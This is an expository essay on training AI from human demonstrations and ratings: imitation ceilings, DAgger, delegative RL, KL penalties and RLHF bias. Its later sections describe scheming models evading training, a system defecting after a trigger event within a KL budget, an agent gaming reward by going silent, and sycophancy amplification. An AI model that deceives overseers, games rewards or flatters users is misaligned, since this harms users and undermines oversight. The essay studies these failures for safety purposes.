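People who judge AI answers may not notice when a preference attributed to them isn't their own. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then justify the choice. Four times per participant, the next page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants detected only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none. One participant chose an answer that attributed the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

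Psychologists call this choice blindness. It suggests that many of these preferences are weak enough for a misleading page to replace them. It doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because an ordinary survey would record the participant's first click, which was their own choice.

Wu also tested how wrong labels affect reward models by swapping some of the training labels. In a model with 86 million parameters, swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. In a model with 2 billion parameters, halving the gap took swapping about 33%. The three-day retest suggested an error rate of 20%, which is between the two, but the comparison is rough because Wu's original labels already contained errors.

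The damage is hard to see, and swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy at predicting preferences by less than one percentage point. Which labels were swapped mattered more. Swapping them on the 30% of pairs that were the closest calls nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the clearest 30% left most of it intact. People's answers are also least consistent on close calls.

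### Demonstrators of unequal skill

A company may not know which of its engineers are the most skilled. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each demonstrator has an unknown skill α, the probability that one of their recorded actions came from the best policy. It also assumes that all other actions come from a single inferior policy that everybody shares. A model learns to guess which demonstrator produced each action, and the method uses these guesses to work out which actions are good.

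For example, suppose two engineers contribute equally, one with a skill of 0.8 and the other 0.2. The probability that an action came from the first engineer is 0.8 if only the best policy would take it, and 0.2 if only the inferior policy would. The actions therefore fall into two groups. The record alone can't show which group is better, because it would fit equally well if both the groups and the skills were swapped. One query to a reliable expert can settle which group is better.

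On simulated control tasks, Pan and colleagues' method beat the alternatives both when demonstrators' skills ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 and when they all fell between 0.05 and 0.15. It did about as well as methods trained only on the good actions. But it requires that demonstrators differ in skill and that at least one of them sometimes takes the best action. If no engineer would ever write the best repair, the method can't find it in their records.

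Sekhari and colleagues extended their method to people who are skilled in different states, such as a database engineer and a browser engineer. No single person has to be good at everything, as long as some way of combining their answers works well.

### Taking over work that no person would have begun

A label is useful only if the person can continue sensibly from the state being labeled. DAgger's bound depends on this ability through the recoverability u, which stays small if the demonstrator can return, within a few steps, to the kind of state they would have reached on their own. Roger and Greenblatt's continuations need the same ability.

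Even correct labels can train the wrong behavior if they are collected in bad states. Laskey and colleagues imagine a racing car that can take a paved road or a muddy one. An early policy takes the muddy road. The label at the fork is to turn onto the paved road, but all the later labels are for driving well in mud. The learner can match nearly all the labels and still take the muddy road every time.

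They proved that more data may never correct this. In their example, the learner has to turn the same way at three junctions in a row, and the best policy is always to turn left. A learner that turns right at the first junction enters a branch where right is correct at the other two. Each run then adds one label for left and two for right, so the learner follows the majority and keeps turning right forever. This can happen if most of the initial demonstrations slipped into the right-hand branch. With a 25% chance of slipping, the probability of a bad start is 25% after one demonstration and about 0.04% after ten. A learner that only watched demonstrations would eventually settle on left.

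This doesn't contradict DAgger's theorem, which compares the learner with the best policy on the states it collected. A learner that could turn differently at each junction would avoid the problem, so it is less serious for large neural networks. In Laskey and colleagues' grid simulation, robot-centred sampling had a clear advantage for a simple learner and almost none for a flexible one.

Flexibility doesn't help if the person has nothing useful to say. Suppose the assistant has rebuilt the payment system on a design that no engineer understands. If there is a backup, engineers can always tell it to undo the work, which limits u to the effort of starting again. But the assistant then learns to abandon designs that people don't understand, including good ones. Sekhari and colleagues' theorem requires less here, because people's answers need a clear favourite only in states that an error-free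 demonstrator could reach.

### What the person knows and the system doesn't

The system must have the information the person acts on. In Ross and colleagues' Mario experiment, the planner that taught the learner had a full view of the game, while the learner had only a grid of 22 × 22 cells around Mario and a short history of earlier images and actions. The planner might jump because an enemy stood just outside the grid, but would keep running if there were no enemy, even though the grid and history looked the same in both cases. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) describes the same difficulty for a robot whose teacher sees objects hidden from the robot's camera.

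If the two cases are equally common, no policy based on what the learner sees can agree with the planner more than half the time. More labels don't reduce this error, because it is part of ε_N, the error of the best policy available. DAgger's guarantee still holds but is weaker. Cohen and colleagues' theorems no longer apply, because they assume realizability. Mario still got most of the way through an average stage, so a learner can make progress despite missing information. Ross and colleagues don't attribute the shortfall to missing information, and it may have come from their simple learner.

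A person who already knows something also never shows how to find it out. If engineers hear in a meeting that the payment provider will change its rules, their code will allow for the change. An assistant that imitates them sees the code but never learns to check the provider's announcements. *Racing the Clock* (2026), which trains robots to search for objects, therefore compares a teacher that knows where the object is with one that must search room by room.

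The simplest remedy is to give the assistant the notes from the meeting, though sometimes it can infer what it is missing. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) shows that when the learner's history contains all the information in a variable only the expert observes, the learner's bound is the same as if that variable did not exist.

### Which tasks people see

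The tasks sent to people must be a random sample of those that matter. Roger and Greenblatt's estimate of rare intentional failures depends on this. DAgger's theorem has a similar requirement, because its error rate covers all the states the learner reaches.

Developers have good reasons to choose tasks differently. VR-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger save effort by directing people to moments when the system is unsure. But if the assistant is confidently wrong about deleting a table, selecting by uncertainty won't bring that decision to a person. The failure rate among the selected tasks is also a poor estimate of the rate among the rest.

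A developer can correct for the second problem by giving each task a known probability of being shown to people. Suppose people see half of the tasks that look risky and 1% of the others. Each failure they find among the risky tasks then counts as two, and each failure they find among the others counts as 100. This works as long as every task has some chance of being selected.

Discarding answers also changes the sample. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on pairs where the judge had called one answer "much better", because judgements of "slightly better" were too inconsistent. The test was more reliable as a result, but it can't show how the models handle close calls, which had the greatest effect in Wu's experiment.

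### Acting safely in strange states

The person must also act safely in every state where the system relies on them, including extreme ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* points out that most learning theory avoids this requirement by assuming the learner can recover from any error. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) drops that assumption and defines exactly what the person must be like.

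Kosoy begins with two possible worlds. In one, action a earns a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever, which Kosoy calls a trap. In the other, the effects of a and b are swapped. A learner that doesn't know which world it is in can't find out by trial and error without risking the trap. But it can delegate the action to an advisor and see what the advisor does.

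The advisor is "ε-sane" if two things are true in every state:

- The advisor never takes an action that lowers the reward obtainable in the long run.
- The advisor takes one of the best long-run actions with a probability greater than ε.

The learner has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It then does the following:

1. At the start of each period, it picks a hypothesis at random, favouring the more probable ones, and plans to follow the best policy for it.
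2. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If so, the action is safe, because a sane advisor never takes an unsafe one.
3. If the action fails the check, the learner delegates.
4. It updates the probabilities after each step and discards any hypothesis that has become too improbable.

Let H be roughly the number of steps over which the learner values rewards. Kosoy proved that the total loss, compared with the best possible policy, grows as H^(3/4) and the number of delegations as H^(1/4). Ignoring constants, if H is 10,000, the learner loses 10% of the possible reward and delegates about 10 times. If H is 100 million, it loses 1% and delegates about 100 times. The constants can be large, though, because the bound on the loss grows faster than the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5. Having 100 hypotheses therefore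 multiplies the bound by more than 1,000.

The advisor doesn't have to be good at the task. An engineer who finds the best repair once in 50 attempts would be enough, as long as they never do lasting damage. The learner can become better than such an engineer because it observes the reward directly. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* reports a much stronger condition for an earlier version, in which the learner had to infer the reward from the advisor. In that version, the advisor had to be more likely to take the best action than any other action.

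"Never" is strict, so an engineer with a one-in-a-billion chance of deleting the customer table by mistake isn't ε-sane. A learner with an accurate model of this engineer would pass deletion as safe, because the check passes any action the engineer would take with a probability above zero. Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers rare mistakes, though weakly. It also uses only the probability that a person would cause a disaster by acting from the start, so what they would do in states they would almost never reach matters little. Kosoy's advisor, by contrast, has to be safe in whatever state the learner is in.

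Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, doubts that people are safe in this sense. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be different. People may behave sensibly only in a small range of situations, and nobody knows its limits. Even a well-meaning AI could push people outside that range by giving them great power too quickly, or by finding arguments that are persuasive but wrong.

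In one of Dai's examples, a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be sentient, and the player has to decide whether to shut it down. The player has no experience with such choices on which to base an intuition, and leaving the game running isn't automatically the safe option, because it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere. Someone replied that people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is strange. Dai agreed that people can check intuition and reasoning against each other, but pointed out that both can be wrong in the same direction and that what a confused person should do is unclear.

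*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* partly allows for this worry by including "corrupt states", in which the advisor's behaviour stops being a useful guide. The advisor has to avoid these states while their judgement is still sound, so they must recognise the danger before entering one.

### When the work outgrows the people

Four of the seven assumptions don't depend directly on how capable the system is. Whether people label as they would act depends mostly on the interface. Whether their answers are stable depends on the people and on how the developer words the question. Sharing notes can close a gap in information, and a developer can pick tasks at random however capable the assistant becomes. These assumptions can still hold less well on harder questions, since people are less consistent when a choice is close.

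The other three weaken as the system's work gets further from what people could do themselves. Answers take longer when there is more to understand. If reading a state takes eight hours instead of five minutes, the company with one query a second needs 28,800 engineers at any moment instead of 300. Fewer people can continue the work, and undoing it gets harder as the shop comes to depend on designs that nobody else could have written. Safety is the hardest of the three to check. A more capable assistant can reach stranger states and take more actions that nobody can reverse, and an engineer who doesn't understand the system may choose one of those actions without knowing it.

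## Why copying people tends to stop near human ability

Suppose the company's engineers meet all seven conditions and the assistant learns to imitate them perfectly. They still can't write the search routine that runs forty times faster than theirs, so the assistant faces a limit that better labels won't remove:

1. A perfect imitator takes each action as often as the demonstrator would.
2. The demonstrator would almost never take the actions that produce the faster routine.
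3. The imitator will therefore almost never produce it either, and more rounds of imitation only bring its policy closer to one that can't do the task.

Asking the engineers for more labels, as DAgger does, doesn't help, because those labels train the assistant to return to the slower routine. DAgger's guarantee allows the learner to be better than the demonstrator, but nothing in the training encourages it to be.

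The argument that copying people tends to stop near human ability holds when an AI copies one person exactly and works at a human pace. In practice, developers train the AI on examples from many people, run it faster than any of them can work, and often add other training signals.

### Speed, copies and majority votes

An imitator that works 100 times as fast as an engineer does a year's work in under four days, so it could finish some tasks that no engineer could. If an engineer would find the faster routine after 50 years of experiments, the imitator would find it in six months. But it would have to imitate the engineer accurately through 50 years' worth of decisions, and no engineer has left a record that long to train on. The company can also run thousands of copies, though they would all tend to miss the same things.

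Training on many people can help in another way. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, first prove that a ceiling exists and then show a way past it. They assume that k experts label the same kinds of input and that each expert is equally likely to label any one of them. The model that fits the labels best is then the average of the experts' policies:

f(y | x) = (1/k) × the sum of fᵢ(y | x) over all k experts,

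where x is the input and y the answer. Its expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards, and an average can't exceed its largest member. So the model can't beat the best expert.

A model trained to copy people can outperform them if developers change how it answers after training. Developers control the randomness of a model's answers with a setting called temperature. At 1, the model follows its learned probabilities, and near 0 it almost always gives its most probable answer. Suppose each of 100 engineers picks the right repair 40% of the time and each of six wrong ones 10% of the time. A model that copies them is right 40% of the time at temperature 1, but almost always right near 0, because it gives the repair the engineers choose most often. This also works when the model copies a single person whose mistakes are random.

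Zhang and colleagues tested this by training language models on human chess games from Lichess, each time leaving out players above a certain rating. The models saw only the moves and the result, not the rules or the players' ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. Most of the gain came from a few positions, presumably those where a weak player sometimes blunders.

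A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, didn't surpass them. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player isn't like a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. The moves in the third model's training games also varied less in common positions, which left less for voting to correct. Voting removes mistakes that differ from player to player, but it can't supply a strategy that none of the players knows. Zhang and colleagues make the same point and add that their results are no evidence that a model can find solutions human experts couldn't devise.

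*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explores other ways a model can surpass every individual teacher. The researchers invented a world of fictional people and places, simulated experts with partly false beliefs about it, and trained the small language model GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but did only about as well as a single expert at temperature 1. The experts' errors were independent, though, and the researchers point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions.

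Specialisation can help even when a vote would fail, because people tend to write more about what they know. Suppose a database engineer gets 90% of database changes right and 50% of browser changes, while a browser engineer does the opposite. On an even mixture of tasks, each is right 70% of the time. If each makes 90% of the changes in their own area, a model that copies their combined work is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86% of the time in both areas. Zhang and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to label every input.

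A model may also answer questions that none of its teachers could, by combining facts that different teachers know. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that person was born, the model could give the founder's birthplace when neither expert could. Abreu and colleagues argue that this can happen when learning to combine facts is simpler than memorising every combination. A rule for combining facts might apply to many subjects, but the separate facts still have to be in the data.

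### Adding a reward for novelty

Some methods still called imitation learning use a second signal to surpass the demonstrator. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines three rewards. The first is for behaving like the demonstrator, as judged by a network trained to tell the learner and the demonstrator apart. The second is for reaching states unlike the learner's other recent ones. The third is a curiosity reward, which is larger where a model trained on the demonstrations wrongly predicts what will happen next.

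They tried this on six Atari games. The demonstrator was another AI, and the learner saw only the first tenth of the demonstrator's play up to its first lost life. The learner beat the demonstrator in all six games, with an average score 5.33 times as high. The ratio ranged from 11.3 in Qbert to 1.13 in StarGunner, where the results also differed greatly from run to run.

The gains came mostly from the novelty signals. Without the imitation reward, the average was still 4.71 times the demonstrator's score, while a method using only an imitation reward reached 0.37 times. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method works partly because these games reward novelty. On simulated robot tasks, which reward novelty less, the improvement over an earlier curiosity-based method was smaller. A novelty reward can take a learner past its demonstrator, but it also rewards departures that the demonstrator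 had good reason to avoid. For example, a coding assistant could earn this reward by leaving a shop without its customer table, because that would also be a novel state.

### A robot that imitates best by failing

An imitator can also end up far below human ability. Christiano's essay *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, describes a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can copy the person's failures almost exactly, so a robot trained to imitate the person may learn to fail.

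A robot that always fails matches the person in 5% of trials, while one that always stacks slowly never does. The reverse KL divergence, the measure used in on-policy distillation, is also lower for constant failure. It is log(1/0.05), or about 3, for a robot that always fails, and infinite for a robot with any chance of stacking slowly, because the person never stacks slowly. So by many natural measures the best imitation is to fail every time, even though the person would much rather have the blocks stacked slowly.

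Christiano expects most realistic systems to be better than people in some respects and worse in others, so they can't copy people exactly in any complex task. Their behavior then depends on how they approximate human behavior. A developer therefore can't count on the system never doing anything its user wouldn't do. The developer may not even want that guarantee, since it would rule out useful behavior such as stacking objects more slowly than a person would.

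Christiano suggested falling back on maximisation, for example by having a person rate how well the robot's actions achieve what was intended. This gives the robot a reason to stack slowly. He was less worried that people may be bad at the task, because a person could demonstrate it with help from one AI system and so train the next. This is an idea behind iterated amplification.

### The case for accepting the limit

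Some researchers see the ceiling as a safety feature. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced imitator of people would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept its extinction. An AI that did both would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, but an advanced imitator should be a good one. They conclude that anyone who predicts otherwise needs an unusually careful argument, and they answer six arguments that such an imitator would cause extinction.

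*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) argues that because people plan, a flexible learner that imitates their decisions should learn to plan in a similar way, though probably not exactly the same way. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, while the imitator learns to plan without that limit. Such an imitator might seek power as a means to its ends. Krueger was very unsure how much this mattered and noted that small errors in the copy might be harmless.

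Cohen and Hutter restate the worry in terms of simplicity. A learner biased toward simple rules might adopt "achieve X optimally" because it is often simpler than "achieve X as a human would". They reply that a system clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human plans from optimal ones. Even careful human work looks nothing like a plan that begins by seizing control of the world to ensure success. The system also has to explain all its data with one model, and a model that acts like a human in most situations but plans optimally in a few is needlessly complicated. They expect training to make any small change to the model that would improve its fit to the data.

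The reply is persuasive wherever the two kinds of planning lead to different actions in the data. But planning a year ahead and planning without limit might both lead to the same repair of the payment button. Krueger's worry is more plausible if the two differ mainly in situations the engineers never faced.

Cohen and Hutter adapt an objection about deceptive alignment from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. The objection is that a treacherous model could imitate people well throughout training so that training leaves it unchanged. The 2019 paper's examples involve reinforcement learning, and Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt that the argument applies to imitation.

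To deceive its developers, the scheming part of the network would have to believe that it is a program on a computer on Earth and that it will still exist after the current calculation. But in training, that part is useful only for helping to predict what a person will do next, which never requires it to consider what its choices might cause after the calculation ends.

Their other reason is that the scheming part could not protect itself from being changed by training. The network must contain a part that works out what a human would do, and during training the scheming part only has to approve the result, which Cohen and Hutter remark a rock could do. Training should therefore put the scheming part's parameters to better use, and the scheming part cannot prevent this because it can only choose whether to approve. They call this reason less than conclusive because it depends on the network's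 design and is harder to apply if the two parts share parameters.

Both replies are about what training is likely to produce, whereas Roger and Greenblatt assume that the AI is already scheming. A company that accepted Cohen and Hutter's conclusion might still want Roger and Greenblatt's corrections, because the conclusion covers extinction but not lesser harms such as a deleted customer table.

### Whether an imitator can learn as people do

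If imitators are safe but weak, developers may not use them. In 2025, the AI safety researchers Cole Wyeth and Steven Byrnes debated how capable a faithful imitator could become. Wyeth had proposed an approach to alignment based on imitating people. Byrnes objected that this approach would be far too weak, because people keep learning for years while a model trained only to copy them does not. Wyeth replied that since humans learn, a good enough imitation of a human should learn too.

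Byrnes proposed a test involving AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Suppose a developer trains it to a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and records every stage of its progress. The developer then trains another network on this record, stops changing that network's parameters, and has it try to continue the improvement to 3500. Byrnes felt strongly that this would fail. Wyeth thought future imitation learners could succeed if they had a chess simulator and could play about as many games as AlphaZero.

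A developer could instead start with an imitator and let it keep improving by some other method. Byrnes pointed out that the safety argument for imitation would no longer apply to the result. If a program learns Pac-Man from players who spare the ghosts, and is then trained by reinforcement learning on the score, it will soon stop sparing them. Wyeth answered that he meant a system trained only to imitate, using better algorithms that would also copy how people learn.

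In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes (2026) explained why he doubted that a network could learn by imitation how to keep learning. He imagined a network that watches a game-playing program improve over a million rounds of training. Each round changes the program's parameters, and later changes build on earlier ones. Once the imitator's own parameters are frozen, it has to reproduce this whole process within its temporary calculations. An ideal imitator that considered every possible program could do so, but Byrnes argued that the only practical way for a real network to learn the result of a million steps of learning is to run them.

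He also imagined a language model trained on text with all linear algebra removed. He predicted that even if the model were given a textbook on the subject, it couldn't extend it, because it would have to work through the textbook as a beginner for every word it produced. A commenter replied that the model could write explanations for itself, which would make later steps easier. Nobody had run the experiment, and the successes of today's language models don't settle the question, since developers also train them with reinforcement learning.

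Wyeth saw no reason in principle why imitation couldn't teach a system to run a learning algorithm, although he accepted that the system would first need a good one. Byrnes agreed that if a developer had a family of algorithms that included the human one, imitation could in principle pick out the version matching a particular person. He then asked why the developer shouldn't just run a million copies of that person at 100 times human speed. Wyeth thought it might be hard to imitate someone faithfully for 1,000 years, since nobody has lived that long. He also wanted a way to exceed human ability in kind as well as speed.

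Reinforcement learning already offers a way past human ability. Byrnes observed that if no human had ever played Go, an imitator would have nothing to copy, yet AlphaZero could still master the game by playing itself. A company that used only imitation would give up such strategies, while its competitors might not. Cohen and Hutter regard long-term planning systems trained by reinforcement learning as the real danger and want regulators to restrict them while leaving imitators alone. Their case for accepting AI that stops near human ability therefore depends partly on whether governments can prevent others from going further.

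### Rewarding the system but keeping it close to people

A common compromise, already usual in RLHF, is to train a system for reward while penalising it for straying from an imitator. The standard measure of how far it has strayed is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π is the system's policy and β the imitator's, the divergence in state s is

KL(π‖β) = the sum of π(a | s) × log(π(a | s) / β(a | s)) over all actions a.

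With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the coding assistant and an imitator of the engineers have these policies:

| | Disable the button | Change the server | Delete the customer table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 0.70 | 0.299 | 0.001 |
| Assistant | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Contribution to the divergence | −0.17 | 0.12 | 0.46 |

The total is 0.41 nats. Deletion contributes the most because the assistant chooses it 100 times as often as the imitator, though still only one time in ten. An assistant that always deleted the table would have a divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. If the imitator gave deletion zero probability, any chance of the assistant deleting the table would make the divergence infinite.

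Training then maximises the reward minus λ times the divergence, where the developer chooses λ. The best policy for a single decision gives each action a probability proportional to

β(a | s) × exp(reward / λ).

Suppose the reward is based on the number of error messages, and deleting the table scores 10 points more than either repair because it stops all of them. The assistant deletes the table 96% of the time with λ = 1, 13% of the time with λ = 2, and less than 1% of the time with λ = 5. The developer has to choose λ without knowing how large the mistakes in the reward will be.

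A higher λ also discourages good ideas, because the divergence measures only how unusual an action is for a person. If the imitator would produce the forty-times-faster routine once in a million attempts, producing it every time adds 13.8 nats of divergence, the same as an equally improbable trick for fooling the judges. In Christiano's example, the penalty would prevent the robot from ever stacking the blocks slowly.

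### How the penalty can fail

The penalty compares the system with an imitator, which only approximates the people it copies. Suppose the engineers would never delete the table, but the imitator assigns deletion a probability of 0.001. An assistant with the same policy as the imitator receives no penalty, even though its divergence from the engineers' policy is infinite.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, showed that a very capable system could exploit the uncertainty of an ordinary Bayesian imitator, which takes a weighted average of its models' predictions instead of acting only where the leading models agree. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitator can't rule out that the person it copies would do something new. It is especially slow to rule out simple behaviour because it favours simple explanations.

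The proof pairs each model of the person with a twin that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, such as the shop's ten-millionth order. From then on, the twin pursues the reward as effectively as it can. Describing the twin takes Δ extra bits, which specify the event, the reward, how much of it to aim for, and a short program to search for a plan. A model's prior weight halves with each extra bit, so the twin has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. The data can't change this ratio before the event, because the two models have made the same predictions.

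A system that waits for the event and then behaves like the twin therefore has a total divergence of at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, however long it runs. If Δ were 50, the divergence would be about 35 nats. If a developer allowed an average of 0.01 nats per action, the total allowance over 10,000 actions would be 100 nats, more than enough for the system to switch to behaving like the twin.

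More training data barely helps. It rules out twins triggered by events already in the record, but some other simple event has always yet to happen. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

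Limiting the total variation distance, another common measure, instead of the KL divergence makes things worse, because the only actions that become more probable are those that maximize the flawed reward. This is true even if the system is compared directly with the trusted person.

The theorem is about an imitator that considers every computable model, and nobody can build such an imitator. The result matters for safety only if nearly maximal reward requires harmful behaviour and the system is clever enough to find it. Cohen and colleagues think both conditions could hold for an advanced system that can take control of its own reward.

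### The teacher who says nothing

They also looked for the effect in a real language model. An AI agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the language model Mixtral served as both the student and the imitator. The agent earned more reward when an automatic rater scored the student's replies as more positive. The researchers gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation.

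With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing as well, and the rater scored an empty reply as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. The agent also stopped leaving blank lines between turns, which made room for more replies and therefore more reward. The first few silences used much of the 20 nats. After that, Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue, so staying silent used few additional nats. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently.

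A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the imitator would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just said "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent's behavior was further from that of real people than from that of the imitator.

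Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared transcripts and rated unmodified Mixtral's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average.

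The experiment supports only part of the theory. Reinforcement learning turned silence, which was unlikely in the imitator, into a fixed habit. But the theory is about behavior that is simple because it earns high reward, and silence is simple for other reasons. The harm was also mild.

### Comparing the system with a more cautious imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the divergence from an imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed in 2022. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading models of the person gives it. If the true model is among them, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Calculating the divergence involves dividing by these probabilities, so the divergence from the imitator is at least as large as the divergence from the person.

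In the earlier example, two equally weighted models of an engineer gave deleting the table probabilities of 0 and 0.05. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average these to 0.025, so an assistant that always deleted the table would have a divergence of only 3.7 nats. The cautious imitator gives deletion a probability of 0, which makes the divergence infinite. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

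The drawback is that the leading models may disagree so much that every policy has a large divergence. The system must then be allowed to stop, and ideally to ask a person what to do. Nobody knows how to build a practical version for language models. A group of separately trained models might serve as a substitute, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might not include the model that matters.

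They expect the approach to allow "decently-superhuman performance" rather than the best possible, because any penalty for inhuman behaviour also discourages some superhuman ideas. It protects best against actions that people would never take. Among the actions people might take, the system still favours whichever earns the most reward, and for much of the company's work that reward comes from people's ratings.

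## When people cannot tell good work from bad

An engineer can time a faster search routine and approve it even if they could never have written it. Once an AI assistant does better work than its teachers can demonstrate, people can contribute to its training mainly through judgements like this. The assistant then learns to produce whatever the judges approve, including work they shouldn't have approved.

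### The argument in three premises

The argument that this kind of training eventually stops working has three premises:

1. Training on people's judgements can correct only what those judgements mark as wrong.
2. Some work beyond human ability has flaws that judges miss, however much checking the developer can afford.
3. Training makes whatever passes the judges more common.

If all three are true, repeated rounds of training remove the flaws that judges can see and keep or multiply the ones they can't.

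Suppose the assistant drafts 1,000 login pages. 500 are sound, 300 have a flaw that the judges notice, and 200 have a security flaw that they don't notice. Training eliminates the pages with noticeable flaws and increases the other two kinds in equal proportion. Out of the next 1,000 pages, about 714 are sound and 286 have the security flaw. The judges now approve every page instead of 70%, but the share of insecure pages has risen from 20% to 29%.

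That calculation gives sound and insecure pages the same score. Suppose instead that insecure pages score half a point higher, perhaps because they load faster without a security check. If each round starts from the policy the last round produced, and the usual penalty for straying from that policy has weight λ = 1, every round multiplies the odds of an insecure page rather than a sound one by e^0.5, or about 1.65. Among pages without visible flaws, 83% are insecure after five rounds and 98% after ten.

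Insecure pages might also score half a point lower, for example because the same careless habits produce untidy layouts. Five rounds would then reduce them to 3%, even though no judge had noticed the security flaw. The first premise is therefore too strong, because judgements can remove an unseen flaw that tends to occur alongside something judges dislike. A stronger objection to this premise, and the main one, is that a capable model may learn what the judges were trying to reward instead of copying their mistakes.

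### Why more ratings don't remove a bias

Many of the mistakes judges make do no lasting harm, because a majority vote can correct them. Suppose each judge picks the better of two repairs 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority of 101 judges is then wrong only about 2% of the time. Now suppose the worse repair has confident comments and tidy formatting, so each judge prefers it 60% of the time. The majority then picks the worse repair about 98% of the time.

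The same thing happens with numerical scores. If each score has a random error with standard deviation σ and every score is also too high by b, the average of n scores has an expected squared error of

σ²/n + b².

More scores reduce only the first term. With σ = 1 and b = 0.05, the two terms are equal at 400 scores. At 40,000 scores, the typical random error is 0.005, while the bias is still 0.05.

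Over many decisions, a small bias can cost more than everything the assistant loses while it is learning. In the earlier low-stakes example, a bias that cost b = 0.05 per decision added up to 50,000 over a million decisions, five times the permitted loss from learning. The bias cost grows in proportion to T and the permitted loss, ρk√T, only with √T, so they are equal at

T = (ρk / b)²,

which is 40,000 decisions with ρ = 1 and k = 10. Before that point, the company gains more by retraining faster. After it, the company gains more by improving the judges. Halving the bias moves the point to 160,000 decisions, but doesn't remove it.

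### When training makes a flaw more common

How training changes the frequency of a flaw depends on how the flaw relates to the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the exact condition. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong, but their first theorem applies to any behaviour. Let p be how often the starting model shows the behaviour for a given prompt. Let m₁ be the average of exp(reward/λ) over answers that show it, m₀ the average over answers that don't, and Z the average over all answers. If training finds the best policy under the usual penalty, the frequency changes by

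p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

The behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. When λ is large, training changes the model only slightly, and this condition amounts to answers with the behaviour having a higher average reward than answers without it. When λ is small, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh all the others.

Suppose an engineer insists that an unsafe change is safe, and before training the assistant agrees 20% of the time. Correcting the engineer always scores 1. Agreeing usually scores 0, but one time in ten the answer is so flattering and fluent that it scores 4, so agreeing averages 0.4. Mild training (λ = 10) reduces agreement to 19%, but stronger training (λ = 1) raises it to 37%. A developer who tested mild training first would see a small improvement and might conclude that stronger training was safe.

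The increase also depends on the factor p(1 − p). If the starting model agreed only once in 1,000 times, training with λ = 1 would raise this to about twice in 1,000. Training therefore adds little sycophancy to a model that is already confident of the right answer.

Shapira and colleagues argue that training amplifies such a bias but doesn't create it, so its source must be the reward. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement above correction, and the models' behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried. Their remedy is to penalise agreement in the reward just enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. To apply it, a developer has to know that agreement is the problem and be able to detect it, so the remedy doesn't help with a bias that nobody has identified.

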